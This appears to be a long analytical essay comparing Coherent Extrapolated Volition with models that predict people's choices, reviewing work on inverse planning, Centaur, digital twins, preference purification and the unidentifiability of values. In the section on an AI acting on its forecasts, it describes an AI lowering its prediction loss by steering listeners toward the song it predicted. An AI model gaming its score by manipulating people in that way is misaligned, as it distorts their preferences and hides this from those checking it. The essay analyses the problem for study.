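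Armstrong wants a map from every possible intervention to the judgement it would produce. He counts only interventions that would be the first in a given period, such as a week, which limits the AI's power to change a person's values through a long series of questions. In a *one-step* hypothetical, the person faces a question that is new to them, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong calls this a "minimum extrapolation" and the first tentative step of CEV. In the notation, *i* grows by one question and *c* stays the same, because the person doesn't become cleverer or grow up further.

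No one could put every possible question to a person, so the AI would have to estimate the map. Armstrong also expects the map to contain contradictions, because answers depend on the wording, the time and who is asking. When a commenter asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to choose, Armstrong replied that they do a bit of both.

*A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019) describes asking someone what they would pay for a small violin, at different times and in different words. The answers average about 5.5 but are widely scattered. They differ between morning, midday and evening, and they change if the questioner truthfully mentions that the violin is handmade. An AI looking for the person's *true* valuation could take the average, give extra weight to the evening answers because there are fewer of them, or work out which answers represent the person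 best. Predicting the answers is easier, because a model can give one probability for the morning and another for the evening.

Armstrong thinks that in reality the AI could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed and tainted any further answers. A commenter asked why the later answers should be tainted, since opinions usually improve with thought. Armstrong proposes learning how the person values other objects and applying the same patterns to a single answer about the violin. Researchers could fit and score such a model, but Armstrong's example uses imagined answers, so it gives no evidence of how well it would predict.

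### Working backwards from people's mistakes

Some models infer what people want from what they do, while allowing that those people may be making a mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of Alice, who sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth avoids the shop by taking a longer route to the café.

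Their model explains this with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward *d* steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If *k* is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the person would rather have $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind on day 30. Alice doesn't foresee that she will change her mind in this way when she is near the doughnuts, whereas Beth does and stays away.

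The researchers use Bayes' theorem to compare many hypotheses about a person. Each hypothesis combines wants, beliefs, a discount rate, a degree of foresight and a level of random error. A hypothesis becomes more probable if it makes the observed route likely. Beth may have gone the long way to avoid the temptation of doughnuts, or to reach a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed. These explanations lead to different forecasts of what she would have done if someone had told her beforehand that the shop was closed. She would still have taken the long way if she was avoiding doughnuts, but she would have had no reason to if she wanted noodles.

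In one test, the model received three walks by the same imaginary person, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and the café once. It gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, while a model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. The researchers showed the same walks to 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. The 95% confidence interval was plus or minus 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split. Because the walker was imaginary, there were no real preferences to show whether the model or the participants were right. Evans and colleagues wanted future work to find ways of judging models that don't rely on other people's guesses.

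*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a different limit, the effort that planning takes. Its simulated player looks ahead for a randomly chosen number of steps, heads for a promising place it has found, and plans again later. In one puzzle, the player wants one of three gems and needs keys to open the doors in the way. Each key works only once, so a player who uses one too early may never reach the gem. Methods that assume the player can always reach the goal can't explain this failure, which is an ordinary mistake for someone who looks only a few steps ahead.

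Calculating the exact probability of each goal would mean considering every plan the player might have had in mind, which is intractable. The program instead keeps a limited number of guesses about the goal and the plan, extends them as the player moves, and gives more weight to those that match the moves. An approximate version of CEV would need shortcuts too, but here the researchers could compare the results with people's judgements. Eight people watched ten example games and judged which gem the player wanted. The program's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with their average judgements, compared with 0.51 for an older method that assumes random errors in individual moves.

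The researchers also tested the program on 30 games from each of five people. After three quarters of a game, its best guess about the player's goal was correct 79% of the time in the gem puzzle, compared with 33% for a random guess. In a puzzle with five possible words to build from lettered blocks, it was correct 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. These are small pilot samples, and the program chose from a short list of possible goals. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the goals people pursue outside such puzzles are endless.

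An advantage of this approach is that *c* is an explicit part of the model, so we could increase the planning budget and forecast what someone who wants the blue gem would do with more thought. This is a small, computable version of CEV's "thought faster", and experimenters could test the forecast by giving players more time.

### Training a language model on experiments

Both of these teams had to decide in advance what kinds of mistake people make. In *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues instead had a model learn this from data. They collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices, and wrote out each experiment as text. They then trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, further to predict what participants chose, and named the result Centaur. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict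 and capture human cognition*.

The researchers kept back one participant in ten. They also tested Centaur on experiments that it had not seen in training. The preprint gives these average log losses, where lower is better:

| Held-out choices | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' model for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
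| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice between three uncertain rewards instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models. (These are geometric averages, not the share of choices each would have guessed correctly.) The tasks have different numbers of options, so we can't compare these losses with the coin's 0.69 or across rows. The logic questions were based on an American law school admission test that normally offers five answers. If the experiment kept that format, giving every answer a 20% chance would give a loss of 1.61, so Centaur's improvement over Llama there may not mean that it predicted people well.

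The comparison with psychologists' models may also make Centaur look better than it is. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers usually fit those models to each participant separately, then predict that participant's other choices. Testing the models on new people puts them at a disadvantage.

Another criticism is that Centaur gets much of its advantage from patterns in people's earlier answers. Its input for each prediction includes all of the participant's previous choices, and people often repeat themselves or alternate. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested Centaur with different parts of this input removed. It still predicted better than the psychologists' models without a description of the task, but it did poorly on some other tasks without the history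 of choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J. Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the psychologists' models did on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two when only the choices remained. A person given the false order would presumably have pressed J. Centaur did better with the original text, so the instructions had some effect. But instructions are part of *i*, and a model that reacts weakly when they change is a doubtful guide to how people would react to new information.

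### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

Namazova and colleagues also distinguish predicting a person's next choice from generating a realistic series of choices on its own. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The first machine pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and these odds swap after 50 rounds. The player soon finds the better machine, sticks with it, and switches a few rounds after the swap. A model that always predicts a repeat of the player's last choice will be right nearly every time. But if the model has to generate the whole series itself, it will repeat its first choice in every round.

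In this task, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama, but it switched machines less clearly when it played alone, and in some runs it did not adapt at all. The choices it predicted came from a standard learning model, not from people. Two further tasks used human data. In one, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not do this when playing alone. The other was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur had not trained on this test, and a model designed for it was better at both predicting and generating choices.

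Binz and colleagues had judged Centaur more favourably on the exploration task, finding that when it played alone, it performed about as well as human players and explored to a similar degree. The two teams compared different statistics, so Centaur may resemble people in total reward and general style of exploration without reproducing how they respond to the number of turns left.

This matters for forecasts about new information, because the interesting choices are those where people change their behaviour. If only 5% of people do so after reading a letter, a model can score well on the whole group without predicting who will change or explaining why.

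A more recent paper, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026), supports a limited use of Centaur, as a stand-in for human participants in an automated search for theories. The task was to choose between two products with up to five ratings, some more reliable than others. In each of 25 rounds, a language model designed experiments to distinguish between two rival theories, Centaur made the choices, and a language model rewrote the theory that fitted those choices worse.

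The researchers then tested the final theories on ten experiments with real people. According to the best theory, people go through the ratings from most to least reliable and tend to stop at one where the products differ a lot compared with the other ratings. If they don't stop at any rating, they add up the differences, giving more weight to the more reliable ratings. For each pair of products, the theories predicted the share of people who would choose the second one. The best theory was typically off by about 14 percentage points, compared with about 33 and 40 for the two well-known rules the search had started from. Theories from a similar search with human participants were off by about 13, but that search had used the same ten experiments.

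The product task avoided some of Centaur's known weaknesses because each choice was independent of the last and participants got no feedback on their choices. It also closely resembled a task in Centaur's training data. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants when experiments become less like that data, or when the rival theories make similar predictions. The theory that predicted people's choices well was a short program with stated rules, so anyone can run it on a new pair of products without using Centaur.

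### Digital twins of particular people

A *digital twin* is a language model that has detailed information about one person and is meant to answer as that person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes two encouraging early projects. One made twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews, and reported a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Relative accuracy is how often the twins match people's answers, divided by how often people give the same answers when asked again. If those rates are 68% and 80%, the relative accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. The project's data are not public, so outsiders can't check how far the interviews had already covered the survey questions.

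The second project, Twin-2K-500, used more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, on topics including personality, abilities and economic preferences, to build a simulated "twin" of each person. The twins' average accuracy on held-out questions was 72%, which is 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again. But the twins reproduced only about half of the effects that experiments had on the people, and predicting such effects is closer to what a counterfactual model has to do.

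Peng and colleagues invited the people from Twin-2K-500 to 19 new studies and compared each person's answers with their twin's on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by a sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. They also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether people who give higher answers have twins who also give higher answers.

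| What the language model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and political party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins were 75% accurate, only slightly better than the 73% for a model that knows nothing about the person. Random answers were 63% accurate. The 500 questions helped the twins rank people, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. The twins were roughly as informative as a random sample of ten people for estimating the whole group's average answer.

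These results come from GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. The researchers also tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation they got from any version was 0.232. Centaur did worse than GPT-4.1 as the basis for twins, perhaps because the questions were unlike its training data. Better models may improve on this, but they would have to beat the simple baselines as well as match people's answers.

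The twins' errors also followed a pattern. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. They tended to answer perfectly on questions with correct answers, and they avoided some of the errors of judgement that people make. Telling a language model to imitate someone therefore doesn't reliably stop it from using information the person lacks. In P(choice | i, c), both *i* and *c* are wrong, because the model answers as a better-informed and more rational person than the one it is meant to represent.

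Familiar experiments can hide this problem. People often stick with a preselected option. The twins showed a strong effect of this kind in a classic published experiment, but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the language model had learned the published result from its training data. A test of how people respond to new information should therefore use facts and questions that are absent from the model's training data.

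In the mega-study, the correlation between people and their twins was lower when different participants saw different versions of a question. Tests of information treatments always have this design, because some participants see the fact and others don't. A good score on ordinary survey questions is therefore weak evidence that a twin would predict the effect of a letter about electricity prices.

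### When asking a question changes the answer

Experimenters often test a forecast of how new information will change people's preferences by asking them what they want, informing them, and asking again. But the first question may already have changed what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people seem to form their preferences while answering. Their answers can depend on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or price them. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected one less, especially if they had no strong preference beforehand.

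Suppose 30% of households say they would switch electricity supplier when the city first asks, and 50% say so after reading its letter. The first question may have caused some of the increase by making people think about their bills. The city can measure this by asking only half of the households the first question. If 50% of those who answered it say they would switch after the letter, but only 42% of the others do, the question has made the letter more effective. A model fitted to the first group would then overestimate the letter's effect on people who never get a questionnaire.

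This is a problem for any claim that the question merely uncovers a fixed preference. It is less serious for a forecast, because the model can include the question in *i*. But researchers then need data on people who were not asked, and may have to get it from purchases or other behaviour instead of answers.

### When the AI acts on its forecasts

An AI that predicts what people want and gives it to them may change what they want next. Kanwal and Tran treat a person's preferences and beliefs as changing over time, partly in response to what the AI does and how it presents the options. As evidence that this can happen on a large scale, they cite an experiment in which Facebook altered the posts that 689,003 people saw and measured a shift in the emotions they expressed. They also cite research showing that recommendation systems can make people's choices more alike without making them more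 satisfied.

This kind of influence can improve a model's score. Suppose an AI gives each listener of a music service a 90% chance of choosing a certain song, when only 60% would choose it if left alone. If the AI leaves them alone, its log loss is 0.98. If it puts the song at the top of every list, and 90% of listeners then choose it, the loss falls to 0.33. The forecast is the same in both cases, but in the second the AI has changed the listeners' choices to match it, and nobody could tell this from the score.

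Kanwal and Tran describe work by Carroll and colleagues, who model preferences that an AI's own actions can change. The AI then needs a way to decide whether to count the preferences people had before it acted or the ones they have afterwards. One cautious rule allows an AI to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences in the model. Kanwal and Tran think this rule would often keep the AI from acting.

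Experimenters can measure the influence by leaving a random group of listeners alone and scoring the forecasts on them. This works for a music service if the two groups don't share songs with each other. It would not work for an AI that acts on behalf of all humanity, because nobody would be left out. Yudkowsky's procedure has the same difficulty when the AI tries to predict a future that depends on its own output, and replacing CEV with a counterfactual model does not remove it.

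## Does predicting choices show what people value?

A defender of CEV can accept that counterfactual models predict choices and CEV does not, but deny that this is a fault. On this view, CEV defines what it means to get a person's values right, so people who behave differently do not refute it, just as drivers who speed do not refute a speed limit.

Suppose Fred usually writes 54 when his teacher asks him what 7 × 8 is. A model that gives 54 a probability of 80% predicts his answer better than a calculator that shows 56, but the teacher still marks his work with the calculator because she wants the correct answer. A defender of CEV can likewise distinguish the correct answer to a question about Fred's preferences from the answer he would give. Fred makes this distinction himself whenever he looks back on a choice and calls it a mistake. Some of the questions that CEV is meant to answer, such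 as which of two complete futures Fred prefers, are also too long to ask him.

To answer this, the critic needs a further premise, that a model which predicts people's choices better also describes their values better.

### Several explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that we could know everything a person does and still not know what the person wants. They divide a person into two parts. The *reward*, R, gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, according to how much the person wants it. The *planner*, p, is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including the person's skills, biases and bad habits. Together they produce a *policy*, π, which is a complete list of what the person does in every situation. A planner-reward pair fits the person if

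p(R) = π.

We can observe only π, so we have one equation with two unknowns. Similarly, if we know only that two numbers multiply to 12, we can't tell which numbers they are.

Fred asks for box A when he has to guess where the diamond is, and for box B when a friend tells him it is there. The natural explanation is that he wants the diamond and picks the box he thinks more likely to contain it. But three much stranger pairs fit his behaviour just as well:

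- *A perfectly rational Fred* gets a reward of 1 for whatever he actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else. He wants to say "A" when guessing and "B" when told, and he doesn't care about the diamond.
- *A perfectly anti-rational Fred* gets −1 for whatever he actually does and 0 for anything else. He always picks the action he wants least.
- *An indifferent Fred* gets 0 for everything. His planner ignores rewards and simply produces the list of actions.

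We can also reverse the natural explanation. Perhaps Fred wants to *avoid* the diamond but always does the opposite of what he wants, so he picks the box he expects to contain it. Asking him would not help, because his answer is also behaviour. If he says he wants the diamond, the reversed explanation is that he wants to deny it and is again doing the opposite of what he wants.

The indifferent planner ignores rewards, so it produces Fred's behaviour whatever reward we pair it with. His behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward.

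This matters when an AI acts for Fred. Suppose it can give him box B or keep it from him. One of these is worth 1 to him and the other −1, but the AI doesn't know which. If it chooses wrongly, he ends up 2 worse off than he could have been. If it tosses a coin, his expected result is 0, which is 1 below the best. No other policy guarantees a smaller expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a more general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy the AI follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

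### Why simplicity does not pick out the right one

Countless absurd theories also fit the weather records, and scientists deal with them by preferring simpler theories, a rule known as Occam's razor. "Fred wants the diamond" certainly sounds simpler than "Fred hates the diamond and always defeats his own purposes". Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They argue as follows:

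1. Anyone who has a pair that fits Fred can get his policy from it by running the planner on the reward, which takes only a few more lines of code. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone.
2. Each of the three strange pairs is the policy plus a few lines. For the indifferent Fred, for example, the extra lines tell the planner to output the policy whatever the reward is.
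3. The three strange pairs are therefore about as short as any pair that fits can be.
4. A sensible pair also has to separate Fred's wants from his mistakes, and this takes further information, so it is probably longer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Fred's policy takes 1,000,000 binary digits to describe, each strange pair takes 1,000,100, and the sensible pair takes 1,002,000. If every extra digit halves a hypothesis's weight, each strange pair starts with 2^1900 times the weight of the sensible one. All the pairs fit the data perfectly, so no evidence from Fred's behaviour can change this ratio.

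The fourth step is a conjecture. One argument for it comes from experiments on *anchoring*, in which irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much those people would pay for goods. A sensible account of a buyer has to record how much of each price came from the buyer's tastes and how much from the number. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about which behaviour is irrational. Nobody has found a short rule for separating wants from mistakes, though someone still may. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the lack of such a rule as suggestive but not as a proof.

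Even with such a discovery, simplicity would still not rule out the reversed pair. Turning a sensible Fred into his opposite takes only a couple of minus signs, and a programmer who describes people as minimising costs instead of maximising rewards would put those signs in different places. Inventing a programming language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol would require already knowing which pair is sensible. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not solve the problem either.

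People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which wants are likely. They hope a few such assumptions would be enough for an AI to learn the rest from data.

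### Knowing every counterfactual choice

Experiments such as moving the diamond, telling Fred a lie or giving him an extra hour to think could not identify the real Fred, because the proof already assumes that we know their results. π lists what Fred does in *every* situation, including how he responds to any letter, film or question, in any order, even after someone has drugged or manipulated him. We would therefore know P(choice | i, c) for any information that anyone could give him and any limits that anyone could impose on him. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the result covers people whose choices depend on their whole history or look random.

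Scoring forecasts can't distinguish between two pairs that produce the same policy either, because both give the same probability to every choice and so have the same log loss on any held-out data. In the example of the letter about electricity prices, a household that doesn't switch may prefer losing $120 to filling in forms, or it may want the $120 and keep putting the forms off. Both explanations can give the city the same forecast, but switching the household automatically would do it a favour only if the second is true.

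Christiano had earlier asked what could be learned about a person's goals from a complete table of their behaviour, given unlimited computing power. He called this the "easy" version of the problem, but thought it was still unsolved. In a narrow task, such as driving from one place to another, people are nearly rational and a crude model of their errors is good enough. He doubted that such a model would work for designing a city or running a company.

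Christiano also explained why better predictions would not be enough. A perfectly accurate model of a person lets an AI imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the AI has to know which parts of the behaviour to discard, and the model's accuracy doesn't help with that. He expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, and was interested in what would still be missing. He thought the most likely principled answer to what the brain is really optimising was something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by a person's values.

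Knowing how someone reasons might show what they value when their behaviour doesn't, but their reasoning also has to be interpreted. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has an excellent hand, though he could have a better one, and she calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident play, that he has the better hand. If we could read her reasoning as a program, we might see whether she was estimating from the cards or from Bob's manner. To do that, we would first have to interpret a certain pattern in her brain as standing for "the probability that I win".

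### What each side has to assume

The claim the critic needed is therefore false as a general rule, because two models can predict a person's choices equally well and still attribute opposite values to them. But the result doesn't favour CEV. An extrapolation procedure that reports what Fred would say after fifty years of growth picks out one entry in the enormous list π. Nothing in the list shows that this entry, rather than what he says today or what he would say after a year in a cult, gives his real values.

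The Riverside students who watched footage of factory farms bought less meat, and a good counterfactual model might predict the fall exactly. But the prediction wouldn't show whether the footage revealed something they cared about or pushed them with upsetting pictures. Someone building the model can leave that question open if the aim is only to forecast. If the aim is to serve people's values, they have to decide which information and which limits reveal what people want and which merely mislead them.

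*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal post about the same result, illustrates this problem with a simple machine. The machine presses button 0 repeatedly until an outsider presses a third button, X, which makes it switch to button 1. Each further press of X makes it switch again. Even though we know the machine's whole program, we can still say that it wants to press button 0 and that X works like coercive brain surgery, that it always wanted to press button 1 and X frees it from social obligations, or that X changes which button it enjoys.

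A commenter suggested that the right answer is "none", because the question doesn't apply. A pen stops leaving marks when we retract its tip, and nobody asks what the pen wants. The post's author replied that many of people's unexamined values are like the machine, because considerations that may have nothing to do with value can switch them. If so, there may be no fact about some of Fred's wants for either side to discover.

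Another commenter proposed a modest normative assumption, that people learn from their mistakes. A toddler offered a cupcake and a cricket might eat the cricket the first time and cry, but by the fiftieth time reliably take the cupcake and smile. We could then reasonably infer that the toddler prefers cupcakes, despite the early choices of cricket. The assumption works well here, but it would also imply that a smoker whose habit grows is discovering a preference for cigarettes.

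A more ambitious proposal is to assume *resource rationality*, meaning that people make sensible use of limited time and brainpower, so many of their apparent errors are reasonable shortcuts. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this may avoid the problem that simplicity could not solve. The anti-rational Fred would be very improbable from the start, because someone who used his mental resources well would not keep defeating his own purposes. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea. They thought it extremely hard to carry out, and objected that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

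Resource rationality also narrows the gap between the two sides. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend it partly because it gives more weight to decisions that people make after longer deliberation, and links preferences to how people would act if they were more thoughtful, reflective and informed. This is a small step towards CEV, because a critic who uses resource rationality to infer values from a predictive model is also relying on an idealised preference.

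Even experts disagree about what counts as a mistake. In the *Allais paradox*, many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Whatever value u they put on each sum, these choices cannot both maximise expected value. The first requires

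0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.01 × u($0),

and the second requires the reverse. A forecaster can simply record both choices. Someone looking for values has to decide whether one of them is an error, or whether it is reasonable to care about having passed up a certainty. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about this and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

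### Is there a rational self underneath?

Economists have had a similar argument about shoppers. Many economists judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, but psychologists have found that those preferences often change with irrelevant details. A common response is to treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this *preference purification*. In *Nudge*, a book about steering people towards better choices, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made if they had paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. These conditions are close to CEV's "knew more" and "thought faster".

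Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They doubt that any such agent exists. In one experiment they discuss, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another, office workers chose a snack for delivery a week later, and were more likely to pick an unhealthy one, such as a Mars bar instead of an apple, if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. This doesn't show which snack they really preferred.

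They then imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front, and SuperReasoner, who is Joe without any limits on attention, information, intelligence or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts and Joe's own concerns do not settle which is better overall, SuperReasoner still has to take something, and he feels the same pull towards whatever is at the front. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of reasoning that he would break by following that pull. He could adopt a fixed preference to be consistent, but he might have to choose it arbitrarily, and then it would be odd to say that the preference had been hidden in Joe all along.

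They acknowledge that some cases are easier. When electricity companies sell an identical product at different prices, we can safely assume that customers would rather pay less, so buying from the more expensive company is a mistake. Apart from the effort of switching, the letter about electricity prices is close to this case, so it is a poor guide to harder choices.

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questioned these criticisms. He distinguished three of them: that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying such preferences. His critics' reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), reports that he also argued that we can identify Joe's preference without imagining a second agent inside him. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance,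 and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. Hausman also suggested experiments that present the alternatives without bias.

This is a sensible way to treat a friend, and it uses only facts about the actual Joe. But Infante and colleagues point out that Joe may also consistently care about small pleasures and think that people should sometimes be spontaneous. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted not bringing enough money to buy it. If we ask him which is his true self, his answer may depend on where he is at the time. It can also be hard to tell which experiments are unbiased. People sometimes choose one option over another but put a higher price on the other when they value each separately, and neither method is obviously biased.

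Hausman later moved some way towards his critics. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), he says that the standard of purified preferences in *Nudge* conflicts with the finding that people have no stable ranking of the alternatives. But *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification, arguing that it needs no inner agent if it rests on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how the person reasons). This avoids the strange psychology, but consistency alone doesn't settle how much a student values the mug, because the student could consistently value it at $3.12 in both situations or at $7.12 in both.

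CEV has one advantage over *Nudge*. The AI can leave a matter alone when Joe's extrapolated wish has too much spread, whereas the cafeteria manager has to put something at the front of the counter.

### Why idealise at all?

The philosopher David Enoch raised a more basic question in 2005. If things are good for Fred *because* he has certain attitudes towards them, why should the attitudes that count be those of an improved Fred? It makes sense to ask the time of someone with good eyesight and a working watch, because there is a fact about the time that they are more likely to get right. But on a theory of this kind, there is no independent fact about value for the improved Fred to detect. If Fred's attitudes create the value, his present ones seem as good as any. Enoch suspected that philosophers idealise mainly to avoid embarrassing examples, such as the conclusion that an empty box is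 good for Fred because he asked for it.

David Sobel, who had earlier doubted that one person could appreciate every kind of life, answered in 2009 that an attitude counts when it is about the option as it really is. Fred favours box A as he imagines it, with a diamond inside. The actual box is empty, and he has no favourable attitude towards it. We correct his beliefs so that his own concerns apply to the real options, which requires no value apart from those concerns.

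Sobel's answer is convincing for the two boxes and supports the clause "knew more", but it gives less support to the rest of CEV. Thinking longer may help Fred understand what an option involves, but it may also change what he cares about. Removing his hatred of Steve does not correct a belief, so the clause that would remove it has to rely on Fred's present wish to be rid of it. Fifty years of growing up together could give him entirely new concerns, and they would not count as his merely because they suited the real options.

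Someone building a counterfactual model could adopt Sobel's answer as a normative assumption and count only the choices people make when they have an accurate picture of the options. This would exclude choices based on lies or false advertising, but it would not settle Velleman's question of which accurate presentation to use.

### Reasons instead of preferences

Both CEV and its proposed replacement describe people by their preferences, under ideal or ordinary conditions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is the wrong place to start, because a preference only ranks one option above another. People usually rank options for reasons, which they express in terms such as *honest*, *beautiful* or *healthy* that both describe a thing and evaluate it. On this view, people construct their preferences from such values, often at the moment of choosing.

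One problem with starting from preferences is that people's values do not always produce a complete ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may not prefer either option. If they found the two equally good, an extra $10 on one side should settle the choice, but it may not. A utility function gives each option a single number, so one option must score higher or the two must tie. If we force such a choice in an experiment and fit a model to the results, we may be able to predict how often people choose to move but not learn that they could not compare the options.

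Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates each option by several values, combines those judgements as far as possible, and then acts. How the person combines the judgements depends on the context, and the result may be incomplete. They conclude that an AI should follow standards negotiated by the people affected and suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant. These standards would replace CEV as a target, but the proposal leaves open how to judge whether a standard is good.

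Knowing people's reasons can also improve forecasts. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that we can predict that a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if we have never seen the stranger near one, because we know that people value their health. He gives the example of Miriam, who wants a flu vaccination only because she does not want flu. With invented numbers, suppose that flu is worth −10 to her and staying well is worth 0, and that she thinks vaccination would cut her risk from 20% to 8%. Its value to her is then

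(0.08 × −10) − (0.20 × −10) = 1.2.

If Miriam comes to believe the vaccine has no effect, its value to her falls to 0, and we can predict that she won't get the injection. A model that recorded only that she likes vaccinations would wrongly predict that she will.

This gives some support to the claim that better prediction goes with a better account of values, since a model that includes reasons can do better on both. It does not prove the claim, because we could reverse Miriam as we reversed Fred. A Miriam who wanted flu and always defeated her own purposes would also skip the useless injection. But if we assume that she is roughly rational, we can find out what she wants for its own sake by changing her beliefs about what leads to what. We still have to decide which wants to serve. De Font-Reaulx ends with a smoker who wrongly believes that smoking is nearly harmless and would quit if they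 knew the risks, and asks whether an AI should help this person smoke.

### What could show the standard wrong?

People's ordinary choices can't refute a standard for correct answers, but some other check should be able to. If a calculator showed 54 for 7 × 8, the teacher could demonstrate the error by counting out seven rows of eight stones. Someone who defends CEV as the standard for Fred's values has to say what comparable check could show that CEV is wrong about them.

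A defender of CEV could make it true by definition, by using "Fred's values" to mean whatever the procedure returns. No evidence could then count against it. But Fred could reasonably ask why he should care about those values. To answer him, the defender has to claim that the result reflects something about him, such as concerns he already has or a way of thinking he already respects. That claim goes beyond the definition and could be false.

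CEV's defenders accept that its output could be wrong, since Yudkowsky considered a Last Judge and Arbital allows that designers may construe volition badly. To describe how an extrapolation might go wrong is to judge it by something other than its own result. A process that corrupted the extrapolated people might also make them approve of the corruption, as Carlsmith's novel does, so a defender might not be able to rely on their greater wisdom to find the flaws.

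So the defender still has to say, before seeing the result, which findings would count against a particular extrapolation of Fred. Otherwise Fred could not show that any extrapolation of him was mistaken, even an absurd one.

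## Which parts of an idealised-preference proposal can be tested?

Yudkowsky named some findings that should stop an AI from acting on its extrapolation. The AI might fail to predict ordinary moral judgements, people might not readily accept its most modest conclusions once someone explains them, or a human inspector might reject the final result. Other researchers have since proposed further checks, and some have tried them.

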